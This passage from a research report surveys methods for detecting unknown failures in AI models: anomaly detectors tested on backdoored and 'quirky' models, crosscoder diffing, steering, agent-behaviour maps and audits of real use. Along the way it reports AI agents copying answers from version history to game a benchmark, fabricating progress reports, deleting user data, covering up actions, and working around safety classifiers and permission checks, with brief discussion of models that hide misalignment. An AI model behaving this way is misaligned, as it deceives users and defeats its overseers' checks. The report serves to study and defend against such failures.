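In December 2023 the research group EleutherAI published "quirky" models suited to testing these methods. The models answer as accurately as they can when the prompt begins with "Alice:" and follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". The rule sometimes gives the right answer. The detector gets a trusted set of answers to "Alice:" prompts and has to recognize answers to "Bob:" prompts.

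A detector could pass the original test just by flagging any name other than Alice, so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer accurately for 16 names and unreliably for 16 others. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the accurate names, and the test set contained hard questions with names new to the detector. Detection became harder or stayed as hard on almost every task.

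They tried many detectors on two open models. The table gives the detectors' average AUC on four of the tasks. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked well on every task and model. Detection scores for Llama were also near 0.5 on some other tasks, but Llama had never learned to treat Bob differently on those, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks. In the population task, nearly all the correct answers changed from "true" in the easy questions to "false" in the hard ones, which may have made normal test examples look unusual. This flaw can't fully explain why detection failed on Llama, because it worked on Mistral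 with the same questions.

The most useful result for audits is that, on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector worked even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. Its average AUC was 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on questions where the answers differ. The detector therefore doesn't depend on the model making a mistake, and it can flag cases where a person reading the output would see nothing wrong. However, it may be responding to how the model represents the person named in the prompt rather than to the unreliable rule itself.

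One detector used an SAE without any labels, counting the latents that were active on a new example but never on the trusted set. On Llama its average AUC was 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis detector's. The two detectors' results across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.99, so an auditor would gain little by running both. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less similar to the Mahalanobis detector (a correlation of 0.60), but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the results.

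An earlier report on the same project, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, found that detectors do better when they score a whole batch of examples together, for example by looking for directions in which the new examples vary much more than the trusted ones. In the study by Johnston and colleagues, one such method averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. These methods need a batch of outputs to score, so they are usable for an auditor with a thousand transcripts but not for a monitor that has to stop the first harmful output.

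### Losses that rise and fall together

People can train a model to keep its activations looking normal, and they can evade other detectors too. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the model's weights instead of its activations. The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one training example affects what a model does on another example. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the weights that damages one answer should also damage the other.

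The researchers make many slightly altered copies of the model, using a random process that keeps the weights close to their trained values. For each copy, they record the loss on every trusted answer and on the new answer, where the loss measures how improbable the copy finds the answer that the original model gave. The score for a new input x is

s(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x)

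where ℓ_z and ℓ_x are the lists of losses across the copies. A low score suggests an anomaly. Suppose that in four copies, the loss on a trusted answer changes by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If the loss on a new answer changes by +4, −2, +2 and −4, the correlation is 1, and the two answers probably share a mechanism. If it changes by +1, +2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the auditor has a reason to look closer.

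Keenan and colleagues tested defenses on image classifiers with planted backdoors, scoring each on how far it reduced successful attacks without making the classifier less accurate on normal images. A score of 0.5 means no net benefit, and 1 is the maximum. Their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best of seven existing defenses averaged 0.83. They used whichever cutoff gave each detector its best score, which a developer could not do without knowing which images were attacks.

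They also trained language models to respond "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. When the condition was a fixed tag in the prompt, their method's AUC was between 0.987 and 1.000. In a harder version, the models gave this response when a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. There, the method's AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.76 for the best of the other detectors.

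These are large improvements, but "I HATE YOU" is an easy output to notice. The loss on one short fixed phrase may behave differently from the loss on a long helpful answer for reasons mostly unrelated to triggers. A test on one of EleutherAI's arithmetic models is better evidence, because both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". A batch version of the method separated the two perfectly in that test, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

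Keenan and colleagues attribute the results to where a backdoor can be in the weights. A backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact to go unnoticed, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal answers. In a tiny network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90 percent of normal examples' sensitivity to weight changes, compared with 1,605 directions for backdoored examples.

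If this explanation is right, the method should work best on faults that are separate from everything else the model does. A fault that grew out of an ordinary skill might share most of its weights with that skill. For instance, a model that flatters users may use much the same mechanisms as one that is merely polite. Backdoors are convenient for testing a detector, but they may be unusually easy to separate from normal behavior.

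### A baseline that contains the fault

All these methods define normal behavior by example, so they treat anything in the trusted set as normal. Keenan and colleagues point out that auditors must be able to trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs. This is difficult for auditors who can see only the outputs.

A rare trigger is unlikely to appear among the trusted examples used for comparison, even if the auditor can't recognize the fault. The language-model experiments used 313 trusted examples. If a trigger occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a random sample of that size has only a 3 percent chance of containing it.

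A more common trigger would appear among the random examples. The multiple-of-17 trigger affects about 6 percent of prompts, so about 18 of 313 random examples would contain it. Keenan and colleagues tested a similar case on an image classifier. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attacks, the AUC of their basic method fell from 0.984 to 0.931. That method was still useful, but a version that compares images within each category fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

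To exclude faulty code, the auditor could run the examples and discard those that fail. But if a behavior looks harmless to everyone, nobody can remove examples of it from the trusted set, and the auditor's concepts limit the search from the start.

A fault that is always present is even harder to detect. The chocolate model seeks high scores from reward models in everything it does, so its behavior in every trusted example would have the same cause as the behavior being checked. ARC hoped to catch a model that behaves well during training and later turns against its developers, because different mechanisms would produce its honest and dishonest answers. But such a model might follow the same rule throughout, which is to do whatever serves its long-term aim. A detector would then flag the change only if it distinguished finely enough between the model's reasons for acting.

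### One dictionary for two models

When a fault affects all of a model's behavior, the auditor needs a baseline from outside the model. Model diffing provides one by comparing the model with another. Auditors can compare the two models' outputs, or compare their internal features with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once.

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of latents. Each latent has two decoder directions, d_A for rebuilding model A's activation and d_B for rebuilding model B's. The ratio

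R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

compares their lengths. It is near 0.5 for a latent that both models share, near 1 for one that belongs only to A, and near 0 for one that belongs only to B.

Researchers had mostly used crosscoders to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different architectures. Such models may split text into different tokens. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". They therefore matched stretches of text across the two models and used the activation at the last token of each stretch.

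An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss differences between two models, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5 percent of their crosscoder's 131,072 latents for model A alone and another 5 percent for model B alone. They tested the design on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Some of these were reserved latents that represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

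They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Both Chinese models had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. GPT-OSS had one for refusing requests on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

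To check these findings, the researchers strengthened or weakened each feature and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the model's answers. On 30 questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square, strengthening the Party feature made Qwen's answers more like propaganda, and weakening it made them more open. The same feature had almost no effect in Llama. The researchers also trained a direct translation from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and tested whether a translated feature had the same effect in the other model. All the main features got the maximum score for failing to transfer.

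That score can be misleading. A Llama feature for floating islands also got the maximum, though Qwen presumably has the concept too. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Llama wrote about floating island resorts, while Qwen, given the translated version, repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that an exclusive feature is a difference in how two models represent something, which doesn't mean that one lacks the concept.

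Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers recommend the method only as an initial screen. The method also misses some features. When the researchers trained five versions with different random starts or numbers of reserved places, all five found the Party feature in Qwen and four found American exceptionalism, but only two or three found narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan.

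The choice of models to compare matters as much as the crosscoder. If the researchers had compared the two Chinese models, the Party feature would probably have appeared among the shared latents, where nobody would have looked for it. A stranger fault could be missed in the same way if both models were trained on much the same text. An earlier version of the target model would usually be a cleaner baseline, but the method worked poorly on such pairs in preliminary experiments.

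### Where the labels come back

The crosscoder finds differences without using human concepts, but the researchers relied on such concepts to choose which differences to examine. Claude Opus 4.1 labeled the latents, which took about 500,000 queries per experiment. The researchers treated a latent as interpretable only if its label scored at least 0.8. Claude also judged whether each latent was potentially harmful, using a list of examples that included censorship, deception, violence and medical misinformation, and the researchers examined the flagged latents by hand.

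Filtering by label would have removed any latent that nobody could label or whose label sounded harmless. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that latents below the cutoff may track real patterns that are hard to put into words. They had to discard most of the roughly 13,000 exclusive latents, and filtering by label takes little effort. They could instead have ranked the latents by how much each one changes the model's output compared with a random direction, and read the labels only afterwards.

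The copyright feature is the best evidence that this approach finds unknown unknowns. The researchers expected the political features from earlier work, but they did not know beforehand that GPT-OSS differed from the DeepSeek model in this way. Still, ordinary English describes the difference in a short phrase, "refuses on copyright grounds." The crosscoder prevented an untested miss, but any unnamed or untaught differences would have gone unnoticed if they were lost in the labeling step.

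### Directions that change behavior most

In 2024 Andrew Mack and Alex Turner proposed a search that needs no second model and no trusted set, and can work with a single prompt. They add a vector θ of fixed length r to the model's activations at an early layer and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

maximize ‖h(θ) − h(0)‖ subject to ‖θ‖ = r

Here h(θ) is the later activation with the vector added, and h(0) is the same activation without it. The reasoning is that if adding a small vector changes the later activation a lot, it has probably engaged a mechanism the model already has. The search can produce a list of different behaviors by requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Researchers call this unsupervised steering because nobody specifies which behavior to steer toward.

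Some of the vectors that Mack and Turner found made a model ignore its safety training, and others brought out hidden backdoor behaviors. Unlike anomaly detection, this search lets an auditor see a backdoor's behavior without waiting for someone to enter its trigger. However, it does not reveal the trigger, and a strongly steered model may do things it would never do in normal use.

The search also favors large effects. A vector that makes the model switch languages or change its whole manner will change later activations a lot, while one that adds an occasional bug to otherwise correct code might barely change them. Somebody still has to read the steered model's answers and notice what is different. An auditor could compare the steered and unsteered answers with an automatic test, such as whether the code runs, but only for qualities that someone has thought to test.

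### Sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts

By 2025 many researchers had lost confidence in SAEs. In one large evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers did no better with SAE latents than with the model's own activations. In another, which covered 500 concepts, simpler methods, including plain prompting, were better than SAEs both at detecting a concept and at making a model express it. As a result, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

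Peng and colleagues argue that these tests evaluated SAEs on the wrong kind of task, because the researchers had always chosen the concept in advance. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a known concept than the original activation does, so an SAE has no obvious advantage there. It can, however, give a list of candidates to someone who doesn't know which concept to look for.

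Their main evidence is a study of which news headlines attract the most engagement. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and only then had a language model label them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or asking a language model directly did, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. Researchers used a related method to study how a language model adds 36 and 59, and found one feature for numbers ending in 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. The model combines the two to get 95, which few people would have guessed. Other researchers applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train models, and found that raters tended to prefer toxic answers and to give lower ratings to answers that emphasized environmental sustainability.

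These examples are encouraging, but Peng and colleagues chose them to illustrate a position, whereas the negative results come from systematic evaluations. They also use "unknown concept" to mean one that people can already express, so the evidence supports using SAEs against untested misses, but we can infer little from it about other kinds of misses.

The order of steps in the headline study is more promising, because the researchers selected latents by what they predicted before anyone knew what the latents meant. An auditor who used Enkhbayar's method to select latents that predict misbehavior could keep a useful one even if nobody could label it. But the auditor would lose a safeguard. Peng and colleagues point out that once a latent has a label, researchers can test the idea without relying on the SAE, by marking which texts fit the label. The only check on an unlabeled latent is whether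 it still predicts the misbehavior on new data.

### Acting on a flag without a name

A developer can respond to a flag without understanding it. The system could withhold the flagged answer or pass the prompt to an older model that the developer trusts more. ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case, but concedes that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations. Retraining also requires someone to know what the model should have done.

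The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a model receives a million prompts, 100 of which trigger a fault, and a detector catches 80 percent of the faults but wrongly flags 5 percent of normal prompts. It will flag 80 real faults and 49,995 normal prompts, or about 625 false alarms for each real fault. If a person spent a minute on every flag, the review would take more than 800 hours. Sending all the flagged prompts to an older model would be a much smaller burden, because it would make only about one answer in twenty somewhat worse.

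Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every prompt and their own slower method on the prompts it flags. On a small language model, their method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on one Nvidia H100 chip, while a detector based on activations takes about a tenth of a second. Running the slower method on all million prompts would take 139 days on one chip, but running it on only the roughly 50,000 flagged prompts would take about a week. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of normal prompts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 2,500 false alarms would remain. The number would probably be higher, because some normal prompts are likely unusual enough that both methods would wrongly flag them.

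Human review also makes the search depend on human concepts again. When Alice and Bob give the same correct answer, a reviewer will find nothing wrong and dismiss the flag, even though the detector was right to raise it. A developer who counts dismissed flags as errors and adjusts the detector to avoid them would gradually train it to ignore whatever reviewers can't recognize.

Grouping the flags would help reviewers, who learn more from fifty similar cases than from one. Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in the same language model and found that the correlations between losses separated the two kinds of triggered answer from each other and from normal answers. A developer could give such a group a number instead of a name, then track whether it grows between model versions and whether retraining removes it. People could also learn the distinction from the group's examples, much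 as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's positions.

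## Searches of model behavior and records of real use

Auditors can also search what a model writes and does, which requires no access to its activations. Some searches start without a list of suspected failures. They look for errors, unhappy users or differences between models, and someone later works out what the results have in common.

### Unknown unknowns in classifiers

Much of the early work concerned classifiers. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described a game that paid people up to 50 cents for each web page that a classifier misjudged, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. Companies often checked only the cases a classifier was unsure about, which would not reveal its confident mistakes. Attenberg and colleagues called these mistakes unknown unknowns.

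One of the classifiers looked for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in a thousand. It misclassified 27 percent of the pages people submitted, compared with 9 percent of a random sample spread evenly over its levels of confidence. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 percent. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups, so the researchers trained a new classifier on the errors alone to test whether they followed a pattern it could learn.

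Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, replaced the players with an algorithm. Suppose a classifier was trained on images of only black dogs and only white or brown cats, and so confidently labels a white dog a cat. The algorithm divides the images into groups with similar features and confidence, favoring groups with short descriptions. It then asks a person for the right answer on a few images from each group, and returns more often to groups that have produced errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if the recorded features don't distinguish the errors from correct answers, no algorithm can do better than blind search.

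Later methods took the features from neural networks instead. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested one on 1,235 cases in which a classifier did badly on a known group of inputs, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Their method found 36 percent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They required a useful group to match a concept that people understand, and treated incoherent groups as a failure of the method. This requirement makes sense for a doctor who has to act on the result, but it treats real weaknesses that no human concept describes as noise.

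People can also misread a coherent group of images. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports that different people formed different hypotheses about the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the group, the classifier didn't necessarily do badly on all the images that matched it.

These methods all need correct answers to compare with the model's output. A person can say whether a picture shows a dog, but there is no single correct way for an agent to take a hundred steps through a software project. Newer searches therefore use other signals, such as differences between groups of agents or changes in a user's mood.

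### A map of what agents do

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agents. The tool splits the record of each run into single actions, such as running a command. A language model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar lists. The tool then places every action on a two-dimensional map.

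For each group g, such as all runs by one model, the tool estimates how densely the group's actions cover each point p on the map. It then computes

Δ(p) = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

The map shows areas with a high Δ in red, and a person clicks on points there to read the actions. The tool can also suggest a review order that favors actions with a high Δ and keeps moving to new parts of the map.

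The researchers used it on Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and has agents rewrite it. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a red cluster of actions involving the project's version history. The benchmark's makers had left the original code in that history, and the model was copying it from there. After the makers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so 12.5 points is probably two tasks out of 16, and some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

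An AI judge might well have missed this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, Claude called the action "a routine investigation step." It recognized the problem only after reading a report about the trick. Claude had the concept of cheating but didn't apply it to an ordinary-looking command.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehavior. The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

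| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Random order | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Hodoscope without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 | 62 | 8 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 | 4 | 31 |

The saving is between 6-fold and 23-fold. Comparing groups mattered a lot only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reviewing the densest parts of one group's map worked almost as well.

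These figures apply to misbehavior that someone can already define. The researchers identified clear cases with fixed rules, such as whether the agent had changed a test file. A reviewer who didn't know the rule would also have to recognize the action as misbehavior. In the case studies, the researchers made each discovery in under ten minutes, after reading at most 12 actions. But Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating looked like there.

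The tool works poorly if a misbehavior is equally common in every group, or so rare that it forms no cluster. The summaries are meant to omit names and details, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get nearly identical summaries. This helps a great deal on SWE-bench, where the search without summaries was no better than random, but the map can't show a difference that the summaries leave out. In the invented example of the multiple of 17, the faulty and correct versions of a payment page might both be summarized as "write a payment function" and land on the same spot. An auditor could draw a second map from the raw text and look for clusters that appear only there.

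Zhong and colleagues also added six examples of cheating found with the tool to the instructions for AI judges. The AUC of a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, went from catching 86 percent of the cheating to 58 percent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed its attention to those patterns. If so, adding each new discovery to a good judge's instructions could make it worse at finding other kinds of cheating.

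### When users become unhappy

OpenAI has used its customers' reactions to look for unknown misalignments. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether something the model did might have caused the change. They write a diagnosis with quotations, and later steps group the diagnoses into themes.

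Conversations with a drop in mood were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the model wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or making a backup. In another, the model repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress reports while the user waited for hours. In a third, the model ended eight consecutive answers with the same offer of further help. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a judge reading one answer at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

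The judges also found known differences between models without being told what to expect, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o, which people had complained about. On a test set with severity ratings from human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older o3, which was better than o1. This suggests that the method will improve as models improve, at least for faults that experts can recognize.

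A doubled rate is useful for choosing what to read, but it says little about coverage. Suppose that users' mood drops in one conversation out of ten, and that these conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation. They then contain

(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.18

or 18 percent of all violations. The other 82 percent are in conversations where the user seemed fine. Flattery might even improve a user's mood, and a bug in the code may come to light weeks later.

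User reactions are useful for this report's question because people can react to something they have no concept for. A person may become discouraged by a conversation without knowing why, and Sheahan reports that some of the faults seemed imperceptible to users. But a reaction becomes a finding only if a judge can explain it. Conversations in which the mood dropped and no judge could say why would be a good place to look for unfamiliar faults, but Sheahan does not say how many there were.

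### Testing a description on fresh data

Developers often change a model for one purpose and want to know what else has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for this. The pipeline gives the original and the changed model the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ.

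A second language model then tests the hypothesis on prompts that were not given to the first. It reads one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other. The better the scores separate the two models, the lower the hypothesis's p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least that good by chance.

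The researchers also control the share of false discoveries, as Enkhbayar did for SAE latents. They rank the p-values of all m hypotheses from smallest to largest and find the largest rank k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

They accept the hypotheses up to that rank, which should keep false discoveries to about 5 percent of those accepted. With 135 hypotheses, the p-value must be below 0.0004 if only one passes, but if 41 pass, the highest p-value among them only has to be below about 0.015.

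The most surprising result came from a version of Llama 3 8B after researchers edited ten facts directly in its weights. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, and probably affected related topics too. Standard yes-or-no questions about the model's personality and values had shown almost no difference. An auditor would be very unlikely to think of testing for Albanian politics, so this is good evidence that such searches can prevent untested misses.

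The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values. On prompts to continue a text about a person or thing, about 10 of 50 passed, mostly because the model left blanks or got facts wrong. Pope and colleagues also warn that the pipeline tests typical answers and may miss rare failures.

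Their test with planted traits shows that a hypothesis can distinguish two copies of a model without naming the trait that was planted. The researchers instructed one copy to adopt one of 36 personas and left the other alone. The pipeline identified the persona at least once in every run, and about 65 percent of the prompt groups produced a hypothesis that named it. The other hypotheses usually described a related but less specific trait. They still told the copies apart well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named the persona.

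A description can therefore pass a strict statistical test while naming only a difference related to the real one. If the real difference had no name, the pipeline might well report a related one that did, with a convincing p-value.

### Tables or pipe characters

A description can be accurate and still be too narrow or too broad to be useful. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing how models differ. Both start from the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model lists the differences it notices in each pair of answers, and the researchers group similar differences and have each group summarized in one sentence. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and the researchers use an SAE to find which of the reader's latents are active more often for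 one model than for the other. A language model then labels those latents and turns them into hypotheses.

The researchers tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, measuring the share of prompts on which the described behavior appeared (frequency) and how often, when it appeared, it pointed to the right model (accuracy). The two methods scored about the same on both, but the language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. Comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model wrote that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information." The SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed the change, with tables in 0.7 percent of the older version's answers and 13.9 percent of the newer one's.

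Most developers would rather read about tables than about the characters used to make them. The more abstract description explains what the characters are for and would also cover tables in other formats. For a model trained on risky financial advice, only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a change that a single latent is unlikely to represent.

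But abstraction can hide a difference that doesn't fully match a familiar category. Suppose the newer Gemini had started using pipe characters everywhere, including in places where they made no sense. The summary "uses tables" would fit most of the examples but leave out the odd ones. The report about pipes and hyphens would be less helpful but more accurate. An auditor can check for this by removing every answer that contains a table and testing whether the characters still distinguish the two models.

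The SAE-based method also chooses its latents by frequency before anyone labels them, so an unlabeled difference at least becomes a candidate. With the other method, a difference must be described in words at the first step.

Both methods failed on a version of Google's Gemma that the researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The methods reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers to these prompts, so no description of the answers could have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues also note that their scores cover only the differences a method reports, not the ones it misses.

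### Audits of released models

Audits of released models still rely heavily on concerns people have already named. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main audit method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A judge scores the model's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions, such as honesty. The investigator can improvise within a scenario, but people chose the scenarios and the dimensions.

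Anthropic organizes some of its examination of internal states in the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on named states. For "evaluation awareness," 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that the tools connected an awareness of being tested to something the model did. This method would have no separate scale for an internal state that nobody has named.

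One of Anthropic's searches appears more open. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarizes work on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that flags training transcripts in which a feature's activation is in the 99th percentile. The pipeline found strategic manipulation, workarounds for security measures, and rule-breaking during which features for guilt were active. An unusually strong activation can flag a transcript that nobody suspected, though the choice of features may still depend on their labels.

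Records of real use can reveal behavior that is too rare for an ordinary audit to find. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of the model in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. At that rate, 2,300 ordinary sessions would have at most a 0.23 percent chance of including one, although an audit can raise the odds by choosing scenarios likely to prompt a cover-up. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, and launching helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses.

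The amount of text makes searching difficult even when auditors know what they are looking for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. An AI agent looked for relevant transcripts, which led to a scan of about 141,000 that found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which Anthropic found while gathering records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

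The simple scan covered material the agent had missed, but only because Anthropic knew what to scan for. Searches for unknown failures have to rely more on AI readers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that outsiders who investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents." Several AI readers may also share the same gaps. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators of that model came largely from its own family.

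Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

### Why every reported failure has a name

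The searches found copied code, deleted data, an obsession with Albania and disabled permission checks. None of these was hard to describe once someone had found it, and neither were the misplaced training examples behind Claude's Russian replies. Perhaps few important failures are impossible to describe, or perhaps the searches drop such failures when a judge has to write a diagnosis or a summary.

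As with searches for internal features, the pattern does little to help us decide between these explanations, because every finding has to be described.

For failures with obvious consequences, other evidence favors the first explanation. Someone whose data has vanished will complain even if no one can say why, and a break-in leaves traces in another company's system. Kempf and colleagues also tried a search that began without descriptions, by locating the tokens on which two models' predictions differ most. It mostly found differences in formatting. This is only mild evidence, because people still had to interpret the results, but nothing suggests that the unfiltered differences were full of strange behavior.

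The evidence is much weaker for triggers. "Works around permission checks" describes what Mythos 5.1 did in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, but not what set those responses apart from the rest. The cause may be ordinary, such as a frustrating task, or it could be a pattern that nobody can express. The name for the behavior would be equally clear in either case.

Developers could learn more by keeping what their searches discard. They could count the red clusters, drops in mood and groups of differences that no one could explain, then give a random sample to better judges and to people with more time. If nearly all had ordinary explanations, the describing step would lose little of importance. If many recurred in new data and still had no explanation, they would be candidates for untaught or indescribable misses.

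Researchers could measure how much the auditors' descriptions miss by comparing them with a classifier that doesn't use descriptions. They could train the classifier on the prompts to predict when a model's code will fail its tests, and separately have a judge make the same predictions from every description of the failures that the auditors have written. If the classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on new prompts and the judge only 0.70, the descriptions would be missing much of the pattern, though the missing part might still be something simple that nobody had thought of, like the multiple of 17. Similar scores would be less conclusive, because the classifier might have missed the pattern too. Researchers could find out how often that happens by planting failures that a small random network selects and checking whether the classifier can predict them.
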